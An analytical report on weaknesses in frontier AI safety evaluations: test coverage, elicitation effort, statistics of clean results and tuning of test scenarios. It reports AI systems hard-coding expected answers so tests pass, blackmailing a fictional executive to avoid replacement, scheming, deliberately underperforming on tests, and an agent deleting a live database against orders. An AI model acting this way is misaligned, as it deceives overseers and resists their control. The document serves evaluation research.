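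These gaps may have made the models look more dangerous than they are. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on the benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. The missing tests cover the practical obstacles that sceptics say would defeat an amateur anyway, so wet-lab trials might have made the models look safer. Given that these trials were missing, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stronger safeguards as a precaution.

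Developers often describe their tests too briefly for outsiders to tell whether an existing test fills a gap. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports with the STREAM standard. OpenAI's report on o3 met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

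System cards from 2026 show that saturation is still a problem. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many of the concrete evaluations, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low involved judgement calls. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. Astra scored 99.99% on one of the remaining tests. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons, but stressed its uncertainty. OpenAI rated Astra "High", its second-highest level, for biological and chemical risk, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

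Ho and Berg's findings on the four silent developers are from 2025 and may not hold for their current models. At the time, readers could spot the omission only because competitors had reported such tests. Readers can't make that comparison if every developer lacks the same test, which is quite possible here because few organisations build biological tests. One of them is SecureBio, as a speaker explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* claims that all the frontier developers have cited its work in model cards or risk frameworks. If SecureBio overlooks a danger, several developers may well miss it too.

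Specialised tools for designing proteins and other molecules may be another shared gap. Ho and Berg mention that these tools could increase the severity of the worst attacks more than language models could. Yet Nabla and Isomorphic Labs give outsiders no access to their latest models, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

### Measuring coverage against an independent list

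An outsider needs a list of harms written by someone other than the developers to notice a gap that the developers share. Coverage is then the percentage of harms on that list for which a suitable test exists. A developer that measured coverage against its own list of tests would always reach 100%.

The four systemic risks in the EU Code are one possible list to compare a developer's tests against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 names three areas that the company tested under its own safety policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. These areas leave out cyber offence, manipulation, and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Code includes. Anthropic also reports tests outside the three areas, including cyber tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 and a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own.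 The comparison therefore does not prove that a test is missing, but an outsider can use it to ask specifically about radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code's categories are too broad to reveal much more. A developer could cover the biological weapons category with a single quiz on which models already score near the maximum. Some harms are also too rare for any benchmark to rule out.

Records of real incidents allow a finer comparison. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026 and involved AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates. For each event, they noted the setting, what triggered the failure, and whether anyone suffered real harm.

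Kumar and colleagues then compared the registry with InjecAgent, a published test of prompt injection. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases. They sorted these cases by setting and found that 434 resembled office assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. The other nine of the registry's twelve settings, including multi-agent systems, had no cases.

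The second comparison, by what set off the failure, reveals more. Every InjecAgent case has an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records have none, and 87 of those involved real harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. InjecAgent tests one kind of attack by design, so a developer that relied on it alone would have no test for this kind of failure.

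An outsider can make the same comparison using a system card. OpenAI tested Astra for prompt injection. It also used realistic workplace settings to test for destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. On this evidence, OpenAI had at least one test for failures that involve an attacker and at least one for failures that don't.

The results depend on how the outsider matches tests to incidents. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's cases to the products they resemble. If they had instead classified the generic software that runs the cases, InjecAgent would have covered one setting, not three.

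The registry is also a skewed sample, as Casper and colleagues would expect, but here the skew can exaggerate the danger. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, and people seldom report safeguards that worked. Vendor disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 of the 487 records, but only 5 of those involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the counts to estimate how often agents fail or to decide which tests matter most. They also declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

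### Harms that are on no list

No list contains a harm that nobody has foreseen or experienced, and such a harm could be worse than anything already recorded. It is also hard to estimate how many such harms there are. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population from how often they catch the same fish twice. Kumar and colleagues reject using this method on incidents that appear in several of their registry's sources, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

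Open-ended testing, which the EU Code requires, can find some unforeseen harms because testers can follow up anything strange instead of working through fixed tasks. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. Its findings depend on its members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a similar caveat that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

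The objection does not apply to harms people already know about. The gap at xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025 concerned biological weapons, which would be on almost any list of harms, so an outsider could have asked all four companies about it.

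## How hard developers try to bring out a capability

A developer that builds a test must also decide how much help to give the model. In one published experiment, the same model scored 2% with a bare prompt and a single attempt, and 100% with better tools and ten attempts. A difference that large could determine whether a company reports a result below the threshold.

### The parts of elicitation

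The effort to bring out a capability has six main parts: the model version, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and any further training.

Testers can avoid refusals like the five in the invented example by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Anthropic reports in its early 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it ran its cyber tests on versions with and without this training so that safeguards would not distort the scores.

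Testers use prompts to tell the model what counts as success, and can include worked examples. Anthropic's testers read failed attempts and rewrote the prompts to address the causes. This helps most when a model has the ability but stops early or formats its answer incorrectly, problems a user could fix in minutes.

Tools let a model try things out, and they usually come in a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and shows it the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four network-intrusion challenges in up to 30 attempts each, although it had standard hacking tools. Anthropic also tested it on three larger simulated networks with Incalmo, a harness that handles the low-level steps of an attack. In five trials per network, the model stole all the target data from two of the three. Because the tasks differed, these results do not show exactly how much Incalmo helped, and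 Anthropic cautions that the harness does not yet work outside these scenarios.

When one success is enough to pass, more attempts raise the score, as in the invented example. Anthropic at one time planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved easily. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it set a stricter threshold of 20%. The model fell below this on a task about removing near-duplicate entries from a file, succeeding in 4 of 30 trials. At a success rate of 4 in 30, ten independent attempts would have about a 76% chance of producing at least one success.

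The computing budget limits how long the model can reason and how many steps it can take. Testers can divide the same budget in different ways. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. For its AI research tests, Google DeepMind mentioned both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both add up to about 32 hours, but many short runs suit tasks that depend on a lucky idea, while a few long runs suit tasks that need sustained work.

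Testers can bring out a capability by training the model further, either on solved examples of the task or to stop it from refusing. This matters especially for models that anyone can download, since their users can do the same. It is hard to find out how much this training adds. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions custom training but does not specify which evaluations used it.

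### What each part added in one experiment

The experiment with the 2% and 100% scores began with CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta published in 2024. In one part, the model has to exploit a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write more data than it has reserved space for. Meta gave each model the program's source code and required a single answer in a fixed format, with no written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on a scale where 1 is complete success. Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

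Glazunov and Brand (2024), two members of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought that these conditions were unrealistically difficult. They built a harness called Naptime that lets a model form a guess, try it and correct it, as human researchers do. It has a tool for browsing code, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check of whether the attack worked, and the model can take up to 16 steps per attempt. They also reran Meta's original prompt, including with repeated attempts, so that readers can separate the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of the harness.

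The table shows some of their comparisons. "Memory corruption" is a second, harder part of the same benchmark, in which the model has to crash a program.

| What changed | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts instead of 1, no tools | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Naptime instead of the bare prompt, 1 attempt | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.71 |
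| Both, with 10 attempts | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| One sentence added to the prompt, Naptime, 20 attempts | Gemini 1.5 Flash, buffer overflow | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| More reliable crash detection, 1 attempt | GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Naptime as well, 1 attempt | GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 32 steps instead of 16, Naptime, 20 attempts | Gemini 1.5 Pro, memory corruption | 0.60 | 0.76 |

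The added sentence told the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to get the full score. Meta's prompt had not mentioned this, and the smaller models apparently did not infer it.

Naptime made a very large difference on the first test and hardly any on the second, at least with one attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on memory corruption even fell with Naptime, from 0.28 to 0.26. So an outsider who knows that a developer used no tools can't correct the score by adding a standard amount.

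Weak elicitation can also hide the difference between two models. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20. With Naptime and the same number of attempts, they scored 0.21 and 1.00. A developer that tested both models only with Meta's prompt would have seen almost no progress. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complex set of tools.

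None of this means that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Glazunov and Brand point out that these small exercises always contain a bug and it is clear how to reach it, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. Meta may have been right about the risk in 2024, but the low scores it reported were poor evidence for that conclusion.

A developer could also object that few criminals have anything like Project Zero's skills, and that Glazunov and Brand had been working on Naptime since mid-2023. Matching their effort would overstate what a beginner could do alone. That is a fair reason to report results for several levels of effort. But one skilled person can write a harness and share it with many beginners.

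### The same benchmark in different hands

Two cases from 2025 involve RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research problems written by METR. A score of 0 means no improvement on a starting solution, and 1 matches a good human solution. Anthropic reported an average of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four of the problems. The previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), had scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it on those four. METR had got 0.51 from that same older model, and the gap between the two testers' results was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

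Some of that gap may come from infrastructure rather than effort. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its infrastructure, which it said it hoped to reduce.

Differences in how the organisations counted attempts may also have contributed, as a correction by Google DeepMind suggests. It first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the seven problems. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) corrected this to 0.73 for the same model, after a recalculation with METR's method that gave credit for several attempts. If Anthropic's figure was also an average of single attempts, the counting method alone could explain much of the gap between it and METR's 0.51.

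The corrected card still reports that the model averaged roughly 10–30% of expert performance, and it keeps the original conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below Google DeepMind's two capability thresholds for AI research, partly because of its "poor median performance". The average and the 0.73 can both be accurate because a typical attempt was poor and the best ones were good. Which matters more depends on whether users can recognise a good attempt. For example, one of the problems is to make a training script run faster without changing the resulting model. A user can time ten versions and keep the fastest, so the best attempt is a better guide than the median for that problem.

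These scores are now out of date. On Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which marks each of METR's published runs only as a pass or a fail, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.97.

The same problem could arise with a current model on a harder test. If a model scored 60% on a test of intrusion skills with one harness and 95% with another, and the threshold for stronger safeguards were 80%, the choice of harness would determine whether the developer needed them.

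If every company's models were tested with the first harness, 60% would be the fairer figure for ranking them. But 95% would be the better guide to what a determined user with access to the second harness could get.

### How small shortfalls add up

Testers can fall a little short on several parts at once. *Frontier Lag* uses public comparisons to estimate roughly how much of its score an AI system keeps when one part is weaker: 53% with a weaker harness, 69% with weaker tools, 90% with less reasoning and 88% with a lower-tier model. If these losses were independent, a test with all four would show only about 29% of the full score. Nine shortfalls that each reduced the score by 10% would leave 39%.

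These figures are only illustrative. In each of the four comparisons, the model changed along with the setting, so the setting did not cause the whole loss. The losses are also not really independent, because more reasoning can make up for a poor tool.

A low score in an early test can also lead to a later test not being run. Anthropic planned to run its hardest cyber challenges on Claude 3.7 Sonnet only if the model had broad success on the medium ones within 30 attempts, or if experts thought it had become much more useful to unskilled attackers. The model solved 4 of 13 medium challenges, so Anthropic did not run the hardest. Skipping tests this way saves effort when the elicitation is good, but if it is poor, the system card will lack the result that might have exposed the problem.

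Developers can partly protect against weak elicitation by setting alert thresholds low. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds "significantly below" the levels at which it thinks a model could cause severe harm. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for help with cyberattacks, the company began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. This margin can make up for modest under-elicitation, but it would have to be very wide to cover a gap like the one between 0.02 and 0.71.

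Outsiders often cannot judge how hard a developer tried. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several parts of their elicitation. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud was "Not Mentioned", though those five may have done more than they reported. Academic papers are not much better. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

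### High scores that mislead

More effort does not always make a score more accurate, because a well-equipped model is also better at finding flaws in the test. After their first run of the memory-corruption tasks, Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs had an unintended shortcut: typing an unexpected character would crash them. When they removed the flaw and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime and 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. With one attempt, it fell only from 0.36 to 0.32, so the flaw had inflated the score most under the strongest elicitation.

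Anthropic saw similar behaviour. In one security challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get its attack to work, so it searched the computer and found the secret string in a file. In a programming task, it made some code seven times faster, then broke some of the calculations and wrote the expected answers into the code so that the tests would pass. An automatic grader that checked only the string or the test results would have counted both as successes.

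Testers can catch such cases by reading transcripts, but every extra attempt adds another transcript to read. Google DeepMind read the best, median and worst RE-Bench attempts, used AI to look for obvious cheating in its tests, and found none.

### What a clean result is worth

In Kaur's formula, a clean result over n independent trials multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ. For a capability test, q₁ is the chance that one trial finds the capability in a dangerous model, and q₀ is the chance that one trial appears to find the capability in a safe model, for example through a loophole.

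Suppose a regulator thinks before the test that a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. With strong elicitation, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, which are Kaur's illustrative figures for a good red-team campaign. A dangerous model would come out clean one time in ten and a safe one nine times in ten. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%.

Suppose that with weak elicitation q₁ is 0.2 and q₀ is 0.05. A dangerous model now gets a clean result eight times in ten. The regulator learns almost nothing from that result, because it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95), or 46%.

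Even the strong result may not be enough for a release. Kaur derives the required evidence from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is dangerous start out even, the evidence has to bring those odds down to 1:100. One clean campaign with strong elicitation brings them to 1:9, a second to 1:81 and a third to 1:729, so the developer would need three, each started afresh.

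How much a test reveals depends on the difference between q₁ and q₀. If a loophole lets safe models succeed 85% of the time and dangerous ones 90%, a clean result leaves a 40% chance of danger, which is little better than a clean result on the weak test. An alarming result would raise the chance only to 51%. The weak test seldom finds anything, but when it does, the chance of danger rises to 80%. A regulator should therefore take an alarm from a weak test seriously, even though a clean result from it means little.

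### When the reader does not know the effort

Now suppose the system card doesn't say how hard the developer tried to elicit the capability, and the regulator thinks strong and weak effort are equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous. A dangerous model would get a clean result 45% of the time (halfway between 10% and 80%), and a safe one 92.5% of the time (halfway between 90% and 95%). The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.925), or 33%.

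The regulator should be more worried if developers tend to make less effort with dangerous models. If they use weak elicitation on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, dangerous models get a clean result 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) and safe ones 90.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9). A model with a clean result then has a 45% chance of being dangerous, almost as high as if every developer had used weak elicitation.

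| What the regulator knows about the effort | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| Strong | 10% |
| Weak | 46% |
| Even chance of strong or weak | 33% |
| Usually weak for dangerous models, usually strong for safe ones | 45% |

To behave like this, a developer needs some idea of the danger before it tests, perhaps from an informal trial. It may not intend to hide anything. For example, it may have less time to test its most capable model because it is in the greatest hurry to sell that one. Nobody knows whether this tendency exists or how strong it is in practice. The nine-in-ten figure illustrates what would follow if it does exist.

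Disclosing the level of effort would help a great deal in this last case. If the regulator knows about the tendency and the card shows that the effort was weak, that choice is a warning sign, and the chance of danger rises to 88%. If the card shows strong effort, the chance falls to about 1%. If the card doesn't describe the effort, the regulator has to assume a 45% chance for both models.

### Why repeating a weak method adds little

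If the trials were independent, a developer could make up for a weak method by using it many times. Thirteen clean results with the weak method would lower the odds that the model has the capability about as much as one clean result with the strong method.

Repeated attempts are rarely independent, because a method tends to fail for the same reason every time. Suppose that seven in ten dangerous models can carry out an attack only with a debugger, and the weak method does not include one. In the other three, each attempt succeeds two times in three. The chance of finding the capability in one attempt is still 0.2, as before. But the testers will never find it in the seven, however often they repeat the method. Even after a thousand attempts that found nothing, the regulator could not put the chance of danger below 41%.

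When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's bare prompt, every success on the buffer-overflow test was a partial one, worth half a point, which the model could earn with an answer of about the right length. They expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with more attempts. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.00 in ten attempts.

Kaur thinks miscounting trials is the most likely way for her formula to make an evaluation look better than it is. If an expert asks a model a hundred questions, choosing each one based on the last answer, that counts as one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without using anything from the first. Test questions written from a common template have a milder version of the same problem. If a benchmark has 25 variants of each template, and the answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions is only 29% of the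 actual number.

A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms is harder to deal with, because it may underperform in every trial and with every tool. Kaur argues that all the results then depend on one decision by the model, so collecting more results cannot help much.

### Harms too rare for testing to rule out

Some models might cause serious harm only once in many thousands of uses. Kaur shows that a clean result then says very little unless the number of trials is huge. Let p be the rate of harmful outputs in a dangerous model, and suppose that half that rate would be acceptable. To multiply the odds of danger by a factor τ, such as 0.5 to halve them, the testers need about

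n ≈ −ln τ / (0.5p)

clean trials. The number grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer. Kaur's exact figures are:

| Rate of harm in a dangerous model | Clean trials needed to halve the odds | Clean trials needed to cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 trials. Even a clean result then cannot halve the odds if the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Such rates matter for widely used products. A model that answered a million requests a day and produced a harmful output once in every 100,000 would produce about ten harmful outputs a day.

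The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, and it will be wrong for many tests. An automated test with short questions could probably be run a million times, which would move the boundary to about 1 in 720,000. A test in which the model spends hours breaking into a network could not be run anywhere near 100,000 times. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare.

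The limit applies to clean results, but one harmful output can be informative even when the harm is very rare. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a clean run of 520 questions barely changes the odds, while a single harmful output among the 520 would almost double them. One success that other testers can reproduce may be enough to show that a model has a capability.

For rare harms, better elicitation is more efficient than more trials of the same kind. If testers can create conditions in which a dangerous model would usually reveal itself and a safe one would not, q₁ is no longer tiny. One clean campaign with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1 provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean answers to fixed questions when q₁ is 1 in 1,000. To claim this, a developer has to show that its method finds the capability nine times in ten, for instance by trying it on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes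 that developers routinely have such models but almost never report the rate.

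## How test scenarios are adjusted until they give a result

To test what a model tends to do, a developer has to invent a situation that gives the model a job, a problem and some ways to resolve it. Testers often revise all three after seeing the model's responses, and these revisions can move the result from one end of the scale to the other.

### Four drafts and a new scoring rule

Suppose the invented developer wants to know whether its model would hide its own mistakes. In the first draft of the test, the model manages a company's servers, breaks a backup and has to write the weekly report. It admits the mistake in all 20 runs. The testers read the transcripts and see that the model often asks its supervisor for help, so in the second draft they put the supervisor on a long flight, but the model still admits the mistake.

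In the third draft, an email warns that the company will replace the model after one more failure, and the model deletes the log of its mistake in 3 of 20 runs. In the fourth draft, the testers tell the model to protect the company's record of uninterrupted service above all else, and it deletes the log in 11 runs. They then notice four more runs in which the model kept the log but left the mistake out of its report. They decide to count these as hiding too, which brings the total to 15 of 20, or 75%. They stop revising the scenario because the result now looks clear.

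Another team could start from the fourth draft and work backwards. It brings the supervisor back because companies rarely leave servers unattended, removes the threat because it seems melodramatic, and adds a line about following the record-keeping policy, as a real employer might. It counts only deleted logs and gets 0 of 20. Both teams can defend every change they made and have an accurate number for the system card.

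The decision to stop adjusting a scenario matters as much as the adjustments themselves. People look for flaws while a result seems wrong and check less carefully once it seems right. During the work for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the study of models embedded in additional software, a programming error produced a false gap of 48 percentage points in one set of scores. Someone found the error by comparing the raw answers with the scores, which a team that had expected a large gap might not have done.

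### What twenty drafts can produce by luck

Suppose a team writes 20 drafts of a scenario, and each has an independent 5% chance of giving a striking result when nothing unusual is going on. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Drafts of the same scenario share most of their text, so their results will tend to agree, and the real chance is probably lower.

Reassuring results can also occur by chance. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs whatever the wording, a scenario draft tested in 20 runs has a 12% chance of showing no misbehaviour. Over 20 independent drafts, the chance that at least one shows no misbehaviour is 93%.

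Testers can easily correct for luck by running the chosen draft again and reporting only the new runs. A fluke that had a 5% chance of appearing the first time has only a 5% chance of appearing again. But the invented team's 75% would probably appear again, because the model really does hide its mistakes in the setting the testers found. A rerun cannot show how unusual that setting is.

### Why a registry would omit the drafts

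A registry that starts counting when the model first runs on a reported task would work reasonably well for the fifty intrusion tasks, which stay the same while the testers try different prompts. But in a propensity test the scenario is the task, so once the testers change a sentence, they can say the earlier draft was a different test, and the registry will contain only the final draft. The early drafts may also have had only a few runs each, perhaps on an older model, and many people would not call that an evaluation.

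If the invented team followed the International Network's advice to record every change, its readers would see the results for all five versions: 0, 0, 3, 11 and 15 out of 20. They would learn that the model hid nothing until the threat was added, that the explicit goal made the biggest difference, and that the last four cases came from a new definition. Even readers who trust the team completely would find this more useful than the 75% alone.

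### How scoring can create or reverse a finding

*Safety Under Scaffolding* measures how much such choices matter after the model has answered. It tested six models from February 2026 on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and inside three kinds of software scaffold. The hypotheses and main methods were public before data collection, and the analysis includes 60,112 scored responses.

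The plan also listed 29 choices that an analyst could make in more than one way. With just two options for each, there would be over 500 million possible analyses. The study's main comparison varied only three choices (which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and what to do with unreadable answers), which gave 18 analyses. An exploratory comparison varied nine choices and gave 384.

A scaffold that splits a question among several copies of the model lowered the safety score by 7.3 points on average, and the score fell in all 18 main analyses. The result was much less stable for another scaffold, in which a second copy criticises the first one's answer. The score fell by 0.8 points in the primary analysis, but there was a statistically significant improvement in about 74% of the exploratory analyses, so a researcher who ran just one analysis could have reported either result.

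The scoring rule made an even bigger difference to some secondary findings. An early version of the paper used a program that recognised refusals by keywords, although the registered plan called for an AI model as judge. The two methods agreed poorly. One effect on DeepSeek's model was a fall of 14.2 points with keywords but a rise of 3.6 with the judge. An apparent information leak affected 39.3% of cases with keywords and 4.4% with the judge. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

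The question format also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided sycophancy in 42% of multiple-choice answers and 75% of free-form answers to the same items, while GPT-5.2 avoided it in 57% and 60%. A developer could therefore make either model look less sycophantic than the other by choosing the format. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the wording alone does not explain the gap.

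The benchmarks in this study do not test for blackmail, deception or sabotage, and results on tests that do may not shift by the same amounts. The study is still good evidence for registering a plan. The author departed from the registered scoring method and later replaced a set of questions that turned out not to measure sycophancy. Readers can see both changes because the original plan is public.

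### The blackmail study

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is a much-discussed case of scenario tuning, and unusual because the company itself described the tuning. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The instructions told Alex to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that day with a model that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

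Anthropic wrote that it developed the scenarios by "iteratively updating the prompts" to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. It also ruled out other options by implying in the text that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. It said that leaving only one option would put all misbehaviour into a single category, which is easier to count and to compare between models.

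Anthropic also tried other versions, including a second scenario in which the model could leak confidential blueprints to a competitor. The rates moved a long way in both directions:

| Change to the scenario | Model and behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small addition to the prompt | Llama 4 Maverick, blackmail | 0% | 12% |
| No assigned goal and no conflict with the company, but still a threat of replacement | GPT-4.1, blackmail | 80% | About 0% |
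| The same change | Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 96% | 86% |
| Instructions not to endanger people, exploit personal affairs or leak secrets | Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 96% | 37% |
| The same instructions | Claude Opus 4, leaking blueprints | 96% | 75% |
| Goal of ethical principles instead of individual autonomy, no threat of replacement | Claude Opus 4, leaking blueprints | 84% | 2% |

A company could have published either the 2% or the 84%, depending on whether it wanted a reassuring figure or an alarming one. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model attempted blackmail, and the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick.

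### What the critics object to

The following month, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. (Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want.) Researchers had been excited by feats such as a chimp signing "water bird" when it first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped for.

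Summerfield and colleagues think that elaborate fictional scenarios can do the same to AI models. They think the blackmail study shows that models can produce unethical behaviour, but provides relatively little evidence about their propensity to do so or how common it would be in the real world. They also suspect that a menacing story makes ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model given two conflicting instructions may waver between them whether they concern its own shutdown or which of two desserts to recommend, so researchers could run the harmless version as a comparison.

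Critics also object to how results are scored. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers' definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such moves could also be bad play.

Some of these charges fit the blackmail study better than others. The critics' complaint about anecdotes is fair when applied to the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test for bots. They point out that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing for the model. Anthropic, by contrast, ran each version of its scenario 100 times, included control conditions and released its code. It had also conceded much of the point about frequency, saying that it did not expect such scenarios to be common and warning of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where a model uses a detail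 such as the affair because it was put in the story.

If the models resorted to blackmail only because they were instructed to serve American interests, removing that instruction should have stopped it. It nearly did for GPT-4.1, but Claude Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 86% of runs. The instruction therefore seems to explain GPT-4.1's behavior well and Claude Opus 4's poorly. Both models could still have been acting out a story, because the emails still contained the threat and the affair.

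### The defence of contrived tests

Anthropic presents the study as an attempt to find harmful behaviour before it occurs in real use, and argues that the results show such behaviour is possible. On this view, tuning the scenarios is legitimate, just as it is for an engineer to keep adding weight to a beam until it breaks. The results would mislead only if they were reported as evidence that the behaviour is common.

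Summerfield and colleagues reply that researchers who care about worst cases still need to show that a behaviour recurs. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of wrong calls can show which. They also reject the idea that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic, since this invites groupthink. But they agree that AI is advancing quickly and that waiting for every possible control could make a finding less useful.

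A high rate over 100 runs shows a pattern within one scenario, but it does not show how far that scenario is from ordinary use. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a LessWrong post responding to Anthropic's study, suggests that researchers could develop a measure of how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action, then compare contrived prompts with those that businesses write. If the blackmail prompt scored far above any prompt in commercial use, readers would know that the 96% rate came from extreme conditions.

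### Newer studies from 2026

Researchers can rely less on one carefully worded story by using many scenarios and changing one factor at a time. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does this with 400 scenarios in which an AI agent has a harmless task and a chance to pursue another aim covertly. Without an explicit long-term goal or any pressure, models schemed in 22–32% of cases. With a goal such as making sure the company keeps using them, they schemed in 74–81%. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 points.

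These rates also depend on how the scenarios were selected. Ruan and colleagues first ran four models through the candidate scenarios, giving them a long-term goal and a light hint about pursuing it, and kept only the scenarios in which at least one model schemed. This makes sense for a stress test, because researchers can't learn what encourages scheming from a scenario in which no model schemes. But even the 22–32% is therefore a rate for scenarios that had already produced scheming. Errors in judging would also let some scenarios through by mistake. If each model had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly judged to scheme, 19% of the scenarios in which no model schemed would be kept.

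The effect of the long-term goal is more trustworthy, because the comparison uses the same scenarios with and without it. The measured effect could still be somewhat too large, since the scenarios were selected with a goal present, which favoured those where goals matter. The results do not seem to depend on which models were used for selection. Two of the tested models, Qwen3-8B and o1, were not used for it, and their rates with a goal were 81% and 74%, similar to those of two models that were (79% and 76%).

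Another weakness resembles one in the blackmail study, which closed off the model's other options. Ruan and colleagues intended every task to be solvable without scheming, but human raters gave a sample of 40 scenarios an average of only 2.7 out of 4 for solvability.

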